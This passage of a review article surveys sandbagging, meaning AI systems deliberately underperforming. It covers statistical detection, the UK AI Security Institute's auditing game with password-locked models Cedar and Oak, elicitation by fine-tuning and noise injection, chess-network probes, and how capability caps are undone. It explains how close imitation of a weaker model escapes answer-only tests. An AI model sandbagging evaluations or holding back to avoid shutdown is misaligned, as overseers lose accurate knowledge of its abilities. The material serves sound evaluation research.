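| Respondent | Easy (of 10) | Medium (of 10) | Hard (of 10) | Z |
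|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.0 |
| Equally accurate at every level | 6 | 6 | 6 | −3.7 |
| Fails the hardest on purpose | 10 | 8 | 0 | +2.2 |

With the usual cutoff of −1.96, the statistic flags the flat pattern. With only 30 questions, it would detect about seven in eight systems that get 60 percent right at every level. So few questions are enough because the test treats the typical respondent's probabilities as known, whereas comparing two profiles requires estimating both. A respondent who deliberately fails the hardest questions is not flagged, because that pattern is more orderly than an honest one. Detecting this strategy as well requires an upper limit on Z.

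*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on medical exam questions in 11 topics. A revised version, with 71 models, calculates a person-fit statistic for each model in each topic and uses the same cutoff. It found improbable answer patterns at every level of accuracy, so the total score would not have revealed them. These patterns were most common among weak models, where most of the flagged cases had three or more correct answers to questions that fewer than a fifth of the models could solve.

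Luo and colleagues attribute these unexpected successes to brittleness in how weak models handle the question format. Guessing is another possible cause, since a model that guesses on 20 hard four-option questions will get about five right, and the study's item-response model doesn't account for guessing. Either way, the prompt asked the models for the best answer and nobody told them to underperform, so a low Z alone is poor evidence of sandbagging. A tester should compare the weakened system's Z with the weak reference's instead of relying on a fixed cutoff.

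Strong models had irregular profiles too. OpenAI's Codex Mini, third in the ranking, scored 9.6 points lower on the easiest group of questions than on the next easiest. Flawed questions can also cause irregular profiles. In the study's original version, 15 questions were harder for strong models than for weak ones. The intended answer to one of these was "all of the above", but the other options were too imprecise to support it.

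### Reordering and rewording

A tester can compare error distributions only on wrong answers, and a system that scores 60 percent gives only 40 of those per hundred questions. Some differences still show up quickly. About 85 answers from each system are enough to distinguish one that answers D 45 percent of the time from one that answers D 25 percent of the time. Counting the letters in a sample of that size would clearly reveal the collapse onto one letter that Gan and colleagues found.

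Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question shows whether a system is choosing by letter or by content. If it keeps choosing the same content, it may have a misconception or be avoiding the right answer. If it keeps choosing the same letter, the question had little effect on its choice. Some genuinely weak models also favour a letter, so the tester has to give the reference model the same reordered questions with the same prompt.

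Rewording questions tests whether errors have a lasting cause. Suppose a tester lowers a near-perfect system's score to 60 percent by replacing four in ten answers, picked at random, with one of the three wrong options, also picked at random. If the tester rewords the questions the system failed, it will fail 40 percent of the reworded questions and repeat its earlier wrong answer on only 13 percent. A pupil who doesn't know how to borrow will fail nearly all the reworded subtractions that require it, and in the same way. Repeating a question word for word is less informative, since a program at a temperature of zero gives the same answer every time. Rodent's noise also depends on the exact position, so a tester would have to swap the colours and turn the board around to get an equivalent position with different noise. Correcting the errors is another test, since most simulated pupils dropped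 their misconception after almost any correction.

The order of the questions can matter if a system tracks its score. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that performs 50 tasks designed to measure dangerous abilities. The evaluators shut the agent down if its total score reaches a limit. Otherwise, it can act freely afterwards. The agent's preferred action earns 78.4 points on average. With a limit of 1,000 points, its best strategy is to take that action for the first 5 to 10 tasks and then mostly choose safer ones. With a limit of 200, it has to hold back much sooner.

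Lack of ability alone wouldn't make an agent's scores fall as its total approached the limit. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test that looks for sandbagging in the sequence of scores alone, but they tried it only on simulated agents. A language model that receives each question separately has no access to its running total, so it would show no such trend even if it was sandbagging.

### Scoring below chance

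A very low score can itself be evidence of hidden ability. Let k_A, k_B, k_C and k_D be the shares of questions for which each letter is correct, and let r_A, r_B, r_C and r_D be the shares of questions on which a respondent gives each letter. If the respondent chooses letters without regard to which is correct, the expected score is

r_A·k_A + r_B·k_B + r_C·k_C + r_D·k_D.

The r values add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the k values and can't be lower than the smallest k. If the correct answers are split 30, 27, 23 and 20 percent among the letters, the worst strategy is to give the rarest letter every time, which scores 20 percent. A respondent who reliably scores lower must be choosing answers in a way that depends on where the correct one is.

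A low score can happen by luck. If the rarest answer letter is correct for 20 percent of a large pool of questions, someone who always gives that letter has about an 8 percent chance of getting 14 or fewer right out of 100. A score of 14 is therefore weak evidence of feigned weakness. A score of 10 is stronger evidence, because the chance of getting 10 or fewer right is about half a percent. Shuffling the options at random for each question makes the test more sensitive. Each letter then has a 25 percent chance of being correct, whatever letters the respondent prefers, and the chance of scoring 14 or lower falls to about half a percent.

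The argument comes from symptom validity tests, which neuropsychologists use to detect feigned impairment. In a typical test, the patient sees a series of pictures, then tries to pick each one out from a pair that also contains a new picture. A patient who remembers nothing will get about 25 out of 50 right, and has a 0.3 percent chance of getting 15 or fewer. Someone who scores that low almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and avoided choosing them. *Below-Chance Blindness* notes that few people who feign an impairment score below chance, so this test alone misses most of them, and clinicians combine several tests.

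Misconceptions can also push an honest score below chance on exam questions, though not on pairs of pictures, so the tester should check how honest weak respondents score on the same questions. Misconceptions can't explain the score of 0.012 in Gan and colleagues' study, because the same frontier model scored 0.968 when nobody asked it to score lower.

The test also can't detect a model that underperforms moderately, because a model that could score 90 percent but deliberately scores 50 is still far from chance.

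### Small models that favour a position

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli tested whether small language models would score below chance when told to underperform. Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, choosing one of ten lettered options without reasoning first. Before collecting data, Cacioli decided that the method would count as promising if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10 percent expected from guessing. After a correction for making 12 comparisons, a combination met that standard if the model answered 29 or fewer of the 500 questions correctly.

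None of the 12 did. The table gives each model's lowest and highest accuracy across the four subjects.

| Model | No special instruction | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30–63% | 27–62% | 2–12% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26–63% | 22–60% | 3–8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26–58% | 16–42% | 11–34% |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the general instruction to underperform, giving the same letter as before on 61 to 89 percent of the questions. Yet their scores in the last column show that they were able to avoid right answers.

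Llama followed the instruction by favouring the middle of the list. It answered E 32 percent of the time and F 26 percent. In physics, its accuracy rose 33 points above its normal level on questions where E was correct and fell 23 points below it where A was correct. A model that was avoiding the correct answer would have done worse wherever that answer appeared in the list. The below-chance test did not detect Llama's underperformance, but counting how often it chose each letter would have revealed it.

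Cacioli kept the options in their original order, but Llama showed the same preference in the later study that rotated them. The results apply to small models that answer directly under an explicit instruction. Larger models may well avoid the right answers instead, as the score of 0.012 suggests, in which case the below-chance test would work.

### Human judges

Statistical tests detect only the differences they were designed to measure, and a person may notice others. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to read a chess engine's internal state, partly so that it could imitate players of different levels. They report that its play passed as human in most trials.

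Judges may be able to tell a program's games from people's even if they label most of the program's games as human. Suppose they label 60 percent of the program's games as human, but also 85 percent of people's games. If half of the games come from each source, the judges are right 62.5 percent of the time, which is better than guessing. It would take about 120 judgments to establish that difference. A test therefore needs games by people of the same rating, and should report how often the judges called those human. The study of Java errors, in which readers took 84 percent of a model's programs for students' work, lacks this comparison.

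The judges also shouldn't know who is playing. Allie's opponents knew they were playing a program, so Zhang and colleagues recommend a proper Turing test, in which players don't know whether their opponent is a program or a person of similar strength. Players' opinions also need checking. Allie's opponents complained of late blunders, yet its predictions of human moves became more accurate towards the end of the game. Both could be true, because many late moves are nearly forced and so easy to predict, while an occasional blunder then is memorable.

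Judges may also respond to timing and resignations as well as moves. They can easily recognize an engine that replies instantly to every move, even if its mistakes look human. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated at 0.70 with people's, and it resigned in 86 percent of the positions where the human player did and in 0.1 percent of the others. To test only whether the moves look human, the tester should hide the timing and stop each game before anyone resigns.

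Software can judge games too. Chess sites that look for cheats have the opposite problem of finding engine moves in a person's play. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* notes that agreement with an engine's top choices is an unreliable sign of cheating on its own, and that better methods account for the difficulty of the position and the player's strength. It suggests using programs like Maia as a baseline and measuring how far a player's moves depart from what people usually play, or from that player's own past games. A tester could apply this to a weakened engine by adding up the log probabilities that Maia gives the engine's moves, as in a person-fit statistic, and comparing the total with those of real players at the same rating.

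### The auditing game

The hardest published trial of these methods on language models is a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team built five models, two of which underperformed unless a password appeared in the input, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team could also compare the models with Llama-3.1-8B, which it knew to be honest.

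The builders made both sandbagging models by training the much larger Llama-3.3-70B to imitate that same Llama-3.1-8B. They trained Cedar, which underperformed on many kinds of task, to match the small model's probabilities for every possible next token, using school mathematics problems, conversations and web text. They trained Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges, using only the small model's written output. Oak's password was the indentation of the tool descriptions. It showed its full ability when they were indented by two spaces and underperformed when they were indented by the usual four.

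Cedar's errors looked like genuine mistakes. In one question, Cedar had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and some chairs. With the password, it correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar wrote a numbered list with the five trombones as one entry and the chairs as another, and added a note to ignore the chairs. It then counted every entry, including the chairs, and answered 8. The small model answered 6. Cedar's training data did not include this question or anything else from the auditors' tests.

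To cause false alarms, the builders gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden switches into Greek. The third, Yew, was the small comparison model itself, padded with extra layers that did nothing.

The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They read transcripts, used software agents to compare them with the small model's transcripts, and tried to get the models to incriminate themselves. They also tested whether worked examples or any of 16 system prompts raised the scores, and used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

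| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | The small model, padded | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak, and they reported that Cedar was the only model they would be confident deploying. They had found nothing suspicious in its transcripts, and prompts raised its scores less than Yew's. Some honest models also improved with prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. The probes consistently pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, so the auditors didn't rely on them.

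The auditors wrongly suspected Yew of feigning weakness, partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, as weak models do. They had expected a more capable model, so they mistook its real weakness for pretense. Similarly, one software agent took Baobab's 49.9 percent accuracy on a science test as a sign that the model was aiming for 50 percent.

In the second phase, the auditors trained models on a single correct example from a test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it, and the auditors became less suspicious of Maple. But they ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges and changed their minds about Oak, so they ended with two right out of five.

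The auditors did better in an earlier practice game, where they caught one of the two sandbagging models from its transcripts and accused none of the honest ones. The builders had made less effort to deceive them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that models trained on the output of a model told to underperform are easier to detect than models trained to imitate a weaker model.

The two games involved ten models and a single team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. The percentages are probably exaggerated because, to win, the auditors had to give every sandbagging model at least 90 percent and every honest one at most 50 percent. They were also not allowed to compare the five models with one another.

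### What a close imitation leaves to find

Every test in this section that uses only a system's answers depends on those answers differing from the weak reference's. If a test wrongly flags an honest small model 5 percent of the time, it will also flag a strong model 5 percent of the time when the strong model gives every possible answer with the same probability as the small one. No test that uses only answers can flag the strong model more often than the small one, because both produce the same answers equally often.

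In practice, imitations are imperfect, but the number of questions needed to detect them grows quickly as they improve. Suppose the weak reference chooses a tempting wrong option 40 percent of the time. The table shows how many questions a tester needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting an imitation that chooses it less often, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| How often the imitation chooses the option | Questions needed |
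|---|---|
| 30% | about 180 |
| 35% | about 740 |
| 39% | about 19,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions, so a benchmark of a few hundred questions can expose a crude imitation but not a good one.

The training method affects how closely a weakened system imitates a smaller model. Gan and colleagues trained their adapter only on the smaller model's answers. To match the smaller model's score, they had to exaggerate the adapter's effect, which also exaggerated its preference for D. Cedar learned from the small model's full probabilities, which Taylor and colleagues found helped it imitate the small model more closely and on a wider range of tasks. The difference in training is only a likely reason for the different outcomes, because the two studies also used different models and tests.

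An imitation of weakness that passes every behavioural test is a success for someone who wants a realistic sparring partner or simulated pupil, but it means an auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether a model is weak or imitating weakness. Unfamiliar questions help only if the imitation fails to carry over to them, and Cedar's did carry over. The evidence that pointed to Cedar came from its internal activity and the effect of further training.

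## What a weakened system can still do

A system that plays or answers badly may lack the knowledge it needs, or may have it and not act on it. Researchers have to examine the system's internal workings to tell which. Chess networks are a good place to start because a single number sets their strength and a short program can check facts such as whether a knight is under attack. Jiao and colleagues examined Maia-2, a network that learned to predict human moves at a requested rating.

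### Positions where the rating setting matters

The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 of its rating settings, with both players at the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions where the network's top choice was wrong at low settings, changed to the engine's best move at some higher setting, and stayed there. They then narrowed these to the 1.15 million where the choice at the lowest setting was a blunder that lowered winning chances by more than ten percentage points. The network's weights are the same at every setting, so only the rating input can explain the change.

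The researchers selected these positions because Maia-2 blunders in all of them at its lowest setting and finds the best move in all of them at its highest. Its accuracy of 14.4 percent below 1200 is an average of the two lowest settings, and all of the correct moves come from the higher of the two. None of the accuracy figures describes how Maia-2 plays in ordinary games.

### Looking for 172 concepts

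Jiao and colleagues wrote a program that labels each position for 172 chess concepts. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether a piece on e4 has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover danger to the king and queen, forks, pins, and features such as open files. In 93.6 percent of the selected positions, the strong move deals with at least one of these concepts that the weak move does not.

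The researchers used probes to test whether Maia-2 registers a concept. The network has two attention blocks, and its internal state after each one can be averaged into 1,024 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the concept as present if the total is high enough. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, block and rating setting. Half of the training positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

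The probes were right 96.0 percent of the time after the first block and 95.9 percent after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across rating settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93 percent at the lowest. The network therefore represents a threatened knight in nearly the same way at both settings, even when it lets the knight be captured at the lower one.

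This is less surprising because the layers that first process the board run before the rating enters the network. Their output is identical at every setting, and the attention blocks add to it instead of replacing it. All 172 concepts also describe the current board. The probes show that a low rating doesn't erase these facts, but not whether Maia-2 looks as far ahead at a low setting as at a high one.

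### Recovering the better moves

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the internal state at a low setting contains enough information to choose the best move. They froze all of the network except its output layer, which converts the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and holds 8.2 percent of the parameters. They retrained this layer separately for each of 71 concepts that had enough positions, using the best move as the correct answer at every rating setting.

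They also tried a method that doesn't retrain Maia-2. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses Maia-2's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers found the features most closely associated with each concept, amplified them by a factor of up to 20, and fed the result back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table shows how often each version found the best move in new positions.

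| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer nearly removed the difference between the settings. At the settings where Maia-2 had missed the best move, its blunder rate fell from 52.5 to 8.0 percent. Amplifying the concept features had a smaller effect, but still a much larger one than amplifying random features. Amplifying the concept features changed the probes' accuracy by less than a point, so the better moves did not come from making the concepts much easier to detect.

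The same retrained layer can read states from both ends of the scale. The researchers trained it only on states from the highest setting, so it could not have learned a special correction for low-rated states, and it still found 80.0 percent of the best moves below 1200.

However, the retraining did not make Maia-2 a stronger player overall. Each of the 71 output layers was trained and tested only on positions where the best move deals with one particular concept. A layer trained on threats to a certain square learns to respond to that threat, which is always right in these positions but not in every game. When tested on other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the unchanged network at every setting from 1200 up. The 82.8 percent therefore shows that the information was available, but it doesn't correspond to a rating.

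It also doesn't show that the output layer causes the weakness. That layer is the same at every setting and doesn't receive the rating. The rating enters the attention blocks, where it changes how parts of the position influence one another. At a low setting, the blocks must therefore produce a different state, which the output layer converts into a worse move. Retraining the output layer compensates for this earlier change.

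### Deeper layers in Maia-3

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) looks for the parts of a network that the rating setting affects. Litman used a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 16 attention heads that pass information between squares. Litman removed the 128 heads one at a time, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much each removal changed the logit of a chosen move.

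He summarised the results as a centre of mass,

Σ (layer × change in logit) / Σ (change in logit),

where the sums run over all the heads and every change counts as positive. If removing heads in layer 2 changes the logit by 3 in total and removing heads in layer 6 changes it by 1, the centre of mass is 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the centre of mass moves to 4, although layer 2 matters as much as before.

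Litman started with forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the centre of mass moved deeper at each of the 18 steps, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Depending on the piece, 47 to 69 percent of the shift came between 700 and 1100, so depth changes fastest at the levels where a designer would want a weak opponent.

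Blunders that left a piece undefended also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even as the network became less likely to play them, so the shift may not simply reflect growing confidence in good moves. The shift was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so it was no larger for harder puzzles.

For knight forks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700, and together accounted for 30 percent of the total effect at the highest setting. In a sample position, the layer 5 head linked valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. Litman's first-pass interpretation is that a higher rating brings in specialised heads without replacing the general one. The results come mainly from one size of network, but he reports that early tests on a smaller and a larger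 version agree.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The findings are compatible because Jiao and colleagues asked whether the network's state contains facts about the board, while Litman asked which heads influence the choice of move. A network can represent a threatened queen equally well at every rating while its deeper heads use that information less at low ratings. The weights stay fixed in both networks, so anyone who can change the rating input can restore the stronger play.

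The studies' findings on forks could still conflict. The 172 concepts include a knight that is already forking two pieces, whereas Litman studied forks that a player could create with the next move. If detecting such an opportunity depends on the deeper heads, Maia-3 may fail to detect it at a low rating, and its weaker play would then partly reflect missing information. The probes on Maia-2 don't rule out the same problem there. A direct test would be to train probes to detect available forks in both networks, at each layer and rating.

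### Password-locked language models

For language models, most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The strong models had seven billion parameters, and the weak model they imitated on programming and mathematics problems had one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

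The main method was fine-tuning (further training) on correct solutions. For tasks with long answers, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. One likely reason is that a worked solution demonstrates good performance at every step, while a single letter gives the model very little to learn from.

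One solution can't teach a model to program, so most of the ability must already have been there. With hundreds of examples this is less certain, because the model may be learning something new. An auditor can check by giving the weak reference model the same training. If the reference model hardly improves and the suspected model improves a lot, the suspected model probably already had the ability.

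Demonstrations in one subject also tended to unlock other subjects, even when each subject had its own password. But the demonstrations had to come from a subject the researchers had locked. Without the password, the models also behaved poorly in subjects outside the locking data, and training on those subjects did little to remove the poor behaviour.

Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. Training on solutions by Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password, however many solutions the researchers used. This is a serious problem when testing a model that may be better at the task than anyone who could write the demonstrations. Even good demonstrations didn't fully recover the ability to explain bugs in programs, probably because the model could not imitate their style of explanation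 well.

If nobody can demonstrate a task but someone can check the answers, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64. This often worked for programming, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts produces about six correct answers per round, while one that succeeds once in 100,000 produces none in more than 99 percent of rounds. Mathematical ability was harder to recover for this reason, and a model locked to produce random text never recovered.

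Greenblatt and colleagues point out that these locks may be unusually easy to open, because the models follow a simple rule and their training made the strong behaviour prominent before hiding it. In a small experiment with networks locked from the start of training, recovering the strong behaviour took two to four times as much data, though still not much. The researchers also did not try to build locks that resist fine-tuning.

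### Later work on hidden ability

Making a model hide an ability is easier than making it closely imitate a weaker model. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues locked models to hide particular abilities, but reported only mediocre success at making one mimic a weaker model. Later, in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the team that built the models made one imitate a small model well enough to fool the auditors, until training it on a single correct answer exposed the imitation.

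Adding random noise to a model's weights can also reveal hidden ability. Tice et al. (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used noise to restore the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to. Noise usually lowers the score of a model already performing at its full ability. A rise is therefore a warning sign of hidden ability, but the absence of a rise doesn't rule it out.

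*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* describes a more targeted intervention. The researchers gave four language models the same 400 questions under an honest prompt and under one that encouraged wrong answers. For each prompt, they grouped attention heads whose activity varied together from question to question. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer strong links within their own groups, in all four models and with all four grouping methods. The drop was 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, compared with a change of at most 0.24 points when they only reworded the honest prompt.

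They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random sets of the same size, on average, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. But choosing the heads required a comparison with honest answers from the same model. An auditor who doesn't know how to get honest answers would need another way to find the heads.

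A model can fail to report an answer it holds internally even when no one has deliberately weakened it, so finding a correct answer inside a model doesn't prove that anyone hid it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time and scored exactly 50 percent. A probe on its internal activity separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it would rank a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96 percent of the time. The model lost this distinction only at the last step, when it produced its answer.

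### How well each method works as a cap

A cap is only as strong as whatever stops someone from undoing it. The table compares the methods on this point.

| Method | What the system keeps | What restores its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Less search or time | The whole network and evaluation | More computing time |
| Random choice of moves | Its ranking of the moves | Playing the top-ranked move |
| Rating input, as in Maia-2 | The weights used at every level | A higher rating |
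| Instruction to do worse | The whole model | Removing the instruction |
| Separate adapter | The original weights | Removing the adapter |
| Training into the weights | Often most of the ability | A password, if there is one, or further training |
| A smaller or earlier model | Only what that model learned | New training, more search or outside tools |

Weakening a system by reducing its search is easy to reverse. Braun's chess network gained roughly 1,600 Elo points from search, and anyone with the program and enough computing time can restore them. A program weakened by choosing moves at random doesn't need the extra time, because it has already calculated which move it rates highest.

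An adapter is just as easy to undo if it comes as a separate file. If the developer adds the adapter's changes to the original weights and releases only the combined weights, a user has no separate adapter to remove. The user can still subtract the changes if the original weights are public, or try further training if they aren't. Correcting the model's preference for one letter would also undo part of the damage from Gan and colleagues' adapter, but they worked out that correction by comparing the model with and without the adapter.

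Developers can also weaken a model by removing knowledge. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method from December 2025 that confines dangerous knowledge to some of a model's parameters so that developers can delete those parameters after training. In a related method from July 2026, developers put such knowledge in separate modules that they can switch on or off. Anyone who has a switched-off module can switch it on again. Deleting the module before release is a stronger cap if the rest of the model has not picked up the same knowledge and retraining the model would be expensive.

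### Treating a weakened release as a limited one

If the developer runs the system and users can only send it inputs, a limit on search or an adapter can keep it weak, because users can't change either. This protection ends if the weights leak. An instruction is less reliable even when users can only send inputs, since they may find a prompt that overrides it. If the developer releases the weights, it's safest to assume that users can recover the original ability, and to judge the release by the unweakened model's score, which the developer can measure directly.

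An outside evaluator may have only the weakened version. The evaluator can start by trying other prompts and roles, which takes little effort, and then fine-tune the model on a few good solutions. A large improvement shows that the original score was too low. If nothing improves, the evaluator has learned less, because a better prompt or better demonstrations might still work. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about prompts, and add that their tests don't measure what a model could gain from outside tools or from extensive training that teaches it new skills.

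Hidden ability matters less in other uses. A chess site loses nothing if its weak opponent could play better. Jiao and colleagues note that a tutor should keep its expert knowledge while adapting its explanations to the learner. A simulated pupil is harder to get right because, as soon as a teacher gives feedback, the model can reveal knowledge the pupil is supposed to lack.
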